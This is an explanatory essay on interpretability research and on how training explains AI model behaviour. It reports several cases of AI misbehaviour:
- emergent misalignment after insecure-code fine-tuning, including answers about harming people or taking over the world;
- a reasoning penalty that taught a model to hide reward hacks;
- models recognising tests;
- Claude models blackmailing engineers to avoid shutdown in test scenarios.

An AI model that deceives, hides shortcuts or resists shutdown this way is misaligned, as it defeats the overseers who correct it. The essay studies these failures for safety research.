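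Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because adding a "bread" direction makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the topic. But the model sometimes reported something unusual before it had named the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. The invented reason shows that a single reply can combine real access to an internal state with a false story about it.

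A 20% success rate is far too low for anyone to rely on such reports. Noticing that a concept is present is also easier than reporting the steps of a calculation. To describe its addition correctly, Claude would have had to report two parallel paths and how they combined.

### Reading what a model does not write

More recent models appear to do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results weaken the argument that a model must write down its steps on hard tasks.

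Anthropic has developed two tools for reading this unwritten content. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on 6 July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes little compute, according to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), an article about the work.

The J-lens improves on an older tool called the logit lens. After its last layer, a model uses a table of weights to score the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that table to activations from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This can give misleading results if the earlier layer stores information differently from the last one.

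Suppose a model has two activations, and at the end the first raises the score of "France" and the second that of "Spain". A middle layer contains (1, 0), but the layers after it swap the two numbers. The logit lens reads "France", although the model is on its way to "Spain". The J-lens first estimates what the later layers will do. It uses a Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each final activation changes when each earlier one changes slightly. Here the table is

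J = [0 1; 1 0]

and J × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which gives "Spain".

In a real model, the slopes differ from one text to another, so the researchers average them over many token positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* defines the lens as applying this average Jacobian to a layer's activations, then applying the model's usual final scaling and its table of token scores. The result is a ranked list of words. Many of them are neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the answer, and the researchers interpret them as concepts the model is using.

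A word on this list could accompany the reasoning without affecting it, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a test with a passage in Spanish. After the intervention, Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish, but it answered "Victor Hugo", a French writer, when asked a separate question that depended on the passage's language. The model seems to use information about the language in at least two ways, and the intervention disrupted only its use in explicit answers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the concepts found by the lens also causally affect the model's answers when it combines several facts.

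If fluent Spanish doesn't depend on the concepts that the lens detects, other automatic processing may not either, so the lens may miss the two paths that add 36 and 59. Even a perfect list of words would show only which concepts are active, not how they interact.

The lens may also work poorly in some models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two small, old models. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, with the two practically equal at the remaining layer. More data and four other checks didn't change the result. Correcting for the later layers therefore isn't always an improvement, though newer and larger models may well behave differently.

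The averaging is a known weakness. If the slope is 1 at three positions and −7 at a noisy fourth, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign for three of the four positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the clusters that produce bad readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

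The other tool describes a model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. This is close to the separate explaining program that Elton had suggested.

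Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which "banana" means that the text is in French, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. Starting from a model that already knows English probably makes this less likely, and the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They still checked important findings by other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

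### Two laboratories change course

The two laboratories behind much of this research have both moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), after disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders. The team says complete reverse-engineering is no longer its main aim and that it now works on specific problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence.

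One reason they give is that models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating, such as recognising tests or cheating on them, while most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps. The other is that the team was disappointed with progress on the more ambitious programme, including its own. Features may be spread across layers, and autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so an ablation can make an important part look unimportant.

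*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress by "proxy tasks", whose results can prove the researchers wrong. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team says it spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of autoencoders without learning whether a better score meant a better understanding. The paper also advises starting with the simplest method available.

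Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Autoencoder features worked no better than this much simpler method, which did not require a full account of the model. However, subtracting a direction can have side effects, and the DeepMind team acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that reduced awareness of being tested caused the change in behaviour.

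The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop. The team still uses autoencoders for discovery, along with probes and steering, and still investigates why models misbehave.

In the discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, some readers disagreed with the change. One argued that planning research around its expected benefits within ten years discourages fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another reader replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if nobody develops a deep theory of intelligence. The objection would be stronger if every large laboratory made the same choice, but when only one team does, other researchers can still pursue the long-term work.

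Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and its own account may be as unreliable as its account of addition.

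Anthropic still does more basic science than this might suggest. Its team studies how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and how they generalise from training to new situations. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how future training will affect a model's behaviour, which would require connecting the mechanisms inside a network to the training data that produced them.

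## Explaining a model by its training, with the insecure-code experiments

Elton's argument against interpreting deep networks does not rule out meta-level explanations, because people choose a network's data, architecture, learning rule and objective and can describe them. A year earlier, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had gone further in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, arguing that it may never be possible to describe a network trained on a complicated world in a way people can grasp. They argued that, for now, people understand such networks best by looking at how they are built and trained.

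### A short recipe for millions of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Training then fills the network with millions of weights, and nobody can explain how these distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is compressibility, because people feel that they understand a system only when they have a compact description of it.

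Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, even counting only reasonable play, with 800 moves and 100 possibilities for each. Knowledge that excluded half of them would hardly help. Go has many instructional books, but any short list of rules leaves out much that would still improve a player's game.

Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to be more like Go. As Elton also noted, researchers can't readily compress ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, which would take more than a day to read out at one number a second. The compressed networks are also no easier to understand. Much of the difficulty comes from the world itself. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. About balloons alone, adults know that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them,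 and that they are red in a famous song. No formula produces these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

The recipe is much shorter. Papers on systems such as AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo name a source of data and then describe four other things in a few equations and procedures:

- the architecture, such as a convolutional network
- the loss function, or objective, such as squared error
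- the learning rule, such as gradient descent
- the optimisation, which for AlphaGo includes its method of searching through possible moves

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues focus on objectives, learning rules and architectures. Someone who knows these can build a similar system for another task, while a set of trained weights is useful for little beyond the task it already performs.

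The training recipe is short partly because it leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, and note that someone who heard a description of every photograph and label in a training set still wouldn't understand the set as a whole. A meta-level explanation that depends on the data is therefore compact only if a short description of the data captures the features that produced the behavior being explained.

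### Understanding without rebuilding

For Lillicrap and Kording, a useful description of a trained network would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. *Curve Circuits* meets this standard for one family of neurons, but nobody has met it for a whole image classifier.

Most questions about a network can be answered without knowing enough to rebuild it. Finding that some neurons in CLIP respond to both images and text explained why it mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, but didn't help anyone rebuild CLIP. A network's method may also be easy to summarize even if its contents can't be compressed. One sentence can explain how to look up a name in a telephone directory, although nobody can shorten the directory without losing numbers.

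Some large networks do have short descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network with 5,000 neurons and room for 25 million connections. Its connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. However, this network is linear and has an unusually simple pattern of connections. Evidence from grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, is a little closer to ordinary training. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), networks typically become simpler inside when they make that jump, replacing memorised examples with something more compressed.

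Lillicrap and Kording anticipate a related objection from physics, that temperature and pressure predict very well what a gas will do even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it. They reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. They allow that a rough description could be interesting or practically useful, but doubt that it could perform the task where the environment is too complicated to summarise. They also concede that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

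The compression argument gives good reason to expect no short and complete account of an image classifier or a language model, but much weaker reason to give up on short accounts of particular behaviours. Similarly, a few words may be enough to describe the 6,000 examples that changed a language model, even though nobody can summarise everything it was trained on.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

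In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a simple Python task and the reply contained a security flaw. (A common flaw is code that puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, which lets the visitor run their own commands on the database.) The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became hostile or deceptive on questions unrelated to programming, and some of their answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

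*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it didn't appear with two other sets of training data:

| The user asks for | The reply contains | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for teaching | Insecure code | No |

These controls identify what in the training caused the hostility. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't make the model hostile, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough. The last row is a more informative comparison, because its replies contain the same kind of insecure code and only the request is different. The hostility therefore comes from training on insecure code given to someone who didn't ask for it, rather than from insecure code alone.

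This explanation doesn't refer to neurons or layers, but it is as causal as the result of a medical trial. The researchers changed one part of the training, kept the rest the same and observed a different outcome. The controls can't show why learning to write insecure code should change how a model answers questions about ruling the world.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't special to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They then trained three copies of GPT-4o on each set. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing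 a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned without wearing away any safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and scored 7% on their measure of misalignment. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary version did.

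Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. A score contains far less information than a written example of bad advice, but rewarding wrong answers still led to broad misalignment. They took this as a sign that training drew on something the model already contained.

### The "toxic persona" feature

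Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model would give misaligned answers. Ten features had the strongest effect.

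The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers kept each intervention weak enough that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. The feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and one activates on long satirical passages of bad advice.

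Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. When fine-tuning rewards insecure code or bad advice, one way to make those replies more likely is to strengthen a character who would give them. That character also does other things, so the model's behavior changes outside the fine-tuning task too. After the reinforcement learning, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the reasoning model's chain of thought.

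This account answers the question that the controls left open, but it has gaps. Wang and colleagues chose the ten features by looking at models that were already misaligned, so the features could be effects of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by finding a group of persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing interventions on them with interventions on the same number of random directions. It also cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction.

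No single feature reproduced the mix of faults seen in any fine-tuned model. Adding the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. In models trained on obviously wrong advice, the "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active and the answers were more absurd, as one might expect. However, this comparison used only one training run per dataset.

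The explanation of the mechanism is also far from complete by the standard of the clock network. The interventions show that a direction in the middle layer affects the answers, but not how the weights changed to activate it or how later layers turn it into advice to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues say that explaining this may require work on circuits.

### Different predictions and different repairs

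Someone who knew only the results for code could predict that another model trained on insecure code would probably turn hostile, but would have no particular reason to expect the same of a model trained on bad advice about cars. The persona account predicts that result, because the same sort of character might write insecure code and give bad advice about cars. It also predicts that intervening on the right feature should make a model misaligned without any fine-tuning, which no description of the data could have suggested.

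The simplest fix is to clean the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong examples in sets of 6,000 and found misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong. For code, even mild misalignment appeared only when three quarters of the examples had insecure replies. A company that checks most of its data could therefore avoid the effect in these cases, though the researchers warn that other studies have corrupted models with much smaller shares of bad data.

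The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score on the test questions was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning. However, each mixture produced a separate model, and the models with 5% bad data may never misbehave. The feature's activity predicted the effect of training on a larger share of bad examples, which is useful to someone deciding whether to keep collecting the same data, but it doesn't prove hidden misalignment.

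Developers can also repair a misaligned model with further training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. Knowing that the original data was insecure code gives little reason to expect health advice to help. The persona account explains why it did, since any good advice favours a better character. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The habit of writing insecure code is therefore at least partly separate from the broader misalignment, and a repair can remove the misalignment while leaving much of the habit.

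The control with the teaching request suggests changing the training prompt instead. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the undesirable replies but rewrite the requests so that the user explicitly asks for them. A model trained on the same insecure code with these requests does not become broadly misaligned. This helps when developers can't remove all the bad examples from a dataset, but they need to know what is wrong with the examples.

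### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn these ideas into a general account of chatbots. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the chatbot's behaviour follows largely from that character's traits. To predict the effect of a training example, one can ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, since training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

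To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest helper rather than a saboteur. An honest helper leaves a security flaw in 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and a saboteur in 80%. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 80/5 = 16. After one example the probability of a saboteur is 16/(16 + 99), or 14%, and after two it is 256/(256 + 99), or 72%. If the user has asked for a flaw, both characters would supply one in, say, 95% of cases. The odds then don't change, so the probability stays at 1% after any number of examples.

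The calculation reproduces the pattern in the controls, but it is simpler than real training. It would make the saboteur nearly certain after six thousand examples, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to weights and does not select from an explicit list of characters.

The persona selection model also applies to stranger cases. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

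One weakness of the persona selection model is that almost any result can be matched to some character. A careless or badly trained programmer would also write insecure code. If the models had become sloppy about everything but remained friendly, the persona selection model could have explained that just as well. In the terms Elton borrowed from Deutsch, an explanation that can adapt to either result is too easy to vary. OpenAI's features help because they provide evidence, beyond the behaviour itself, about which characters the training strengthened. In this case, a meta-level explanation and a partly mechanistic one are stronger together than separately.

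Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. Anthropic raises two doubts in its summary of the work. Post-training might give a model goals of its own that don't belong to any simulated character. Also, models learn their characters in pre-training, so longer and more intensive post-training may make them behave less like characters.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Other parts of the training recipe can also explain a model's behaviour. Cammarata attributed the readable neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 to changes in architecture. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example involving the objective, a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing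 code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails, and the penalty for reasoning that reveals a shortcut is 0.5. An openly discussed shortcut then earns 0.5, which is less than honest work. But a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention still earns the full point, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

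Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for the real run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

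The 61% fall counts words rather than shortcuts, so it is less important than it looks. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. The model would then still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but written much less about them.

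Google also had a comparable run from after it stopped making the model's reasoning visible. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Several runs of each kind would make this evidence stronger, because the work on retrained networks showed that two runs can differ for arbitrary reasons.

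This explanation makes it obvious, without any knowledge of the model's internals, that the fix is to avoid penalising the model's reasoning. Google says it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. A mechanistic account would be more useful for a model that has already gone through such training, because people can no longer tell from its reasoning which answers came from a shortcut.

Cheng also reports that an earlier production model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Without a comparison run for that model, a similar cause is only a guess.

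### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

The insecure-code experiments began with a known change to the data. Developers more often have to work in the other direction, from unwanted behaviour in a finished model to its cause in a long and varied training process. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

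- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such acts.
- The behaviour had spread from other parts of the training, such as the tasks that teach skills.
- The safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AI characters.

Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Their most direct evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude, as though the safety training had become attached to the name. They also trained a base model (one that has had only pre-training) on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they made the model misbehave significantly less in the tests.

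The researchers then compared several kinds of further training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't misbehave, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that discuss ethical reasons | about 3% |
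| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about scenarios like those in the tests. Claude had revised each reply in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on the advice data also led to better results on a separate, broader assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

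These experiments are better evidence of what fixes the behaviour than of what caused it. Better safety data might have overcome a behaviour that had another source. Kutasov and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which should have made it worse if that stage had been rewarding blackmail. To identify the cause, they would have to repeat the original training with the suspected parts removed or replaced.

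### Surprises, costs and single answers

Retraining a large model from scratch for every hypothesis is too expensive. Kutasov and colleagues mostly fine-tuned existing models instead, and preferred learning from written examples to reinforcement learning because it let them try many datasets quickly. Automation may reduce the human effort. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, retrained models and improved their benchmark scores for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, without loss of capability. But a higher benchmark score isn't yet an explanation, as the narrow improvement in Sonnet 4.5 illustrates.

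Meta-level explanations also tend to come after the surprising result they explain. Nobody had publicly predicted that training on insecure code would lead a model to threaten humanity, and Marks and colleagues published their account about a year after the discovery. Their account did lead to testable advice, such as adding more stories about admirable AIs to the training data, which Kutasov and colleagues then found to work.

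Predicting how far a change will spread remains difficult. Training on six thousand examples of insecure code altered a model's behaviour almost everywhere, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* is an exception, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that it worked because it taught reasons as well as actions. A theory that only attributes behaviour to the training data is consistent with all of these results. To be useful to developers, it would have to predict which changes will spread.

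Meta-level explanations are weakest on single answers. Suppose someone asks an insecure-code model the same question ten times and gets two hostile replies. The data, objective and architecture are the same for all ten, so they can explain why the model is hostile more often than before, but not why it was hostile in the third reply and polite in the fourth. Medicine has the same difficulty with smoking, which explains why a population has more lung cancer but can't settle why a particular smoker became ill. For the third reply, a researcher could at least check whether the toxic persona feature was active and whether suppressing it would have changed the answer. (Part of the difference may be pure chance, because chatbots usually pick each word at random from the likely ones.)

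### Explanations without causes

Rabiza (2026) also discusses topological explanation, which derives a fact about a system from the pattern of its connections, without referring to training or to a series of steps inside the network. The classic example is Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land. Nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk, because all four areas had an odd number of bridges, and such a walk is possible only if at most two areas do. This explanation holds for every route and mentions no causes.

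A similar explanation applies to the network of 5,000 neurons. The structure of its connections keeps its activity within six dimensions, whatever signals pass through it. Explanations like this could be very useful for showing what a network can't do. But an explanation based only on the layout of connections would apply equally to the hostile insecure-code model and the original GPT-4o, because fine-tuning changed the strengths of the connections, not their layout.
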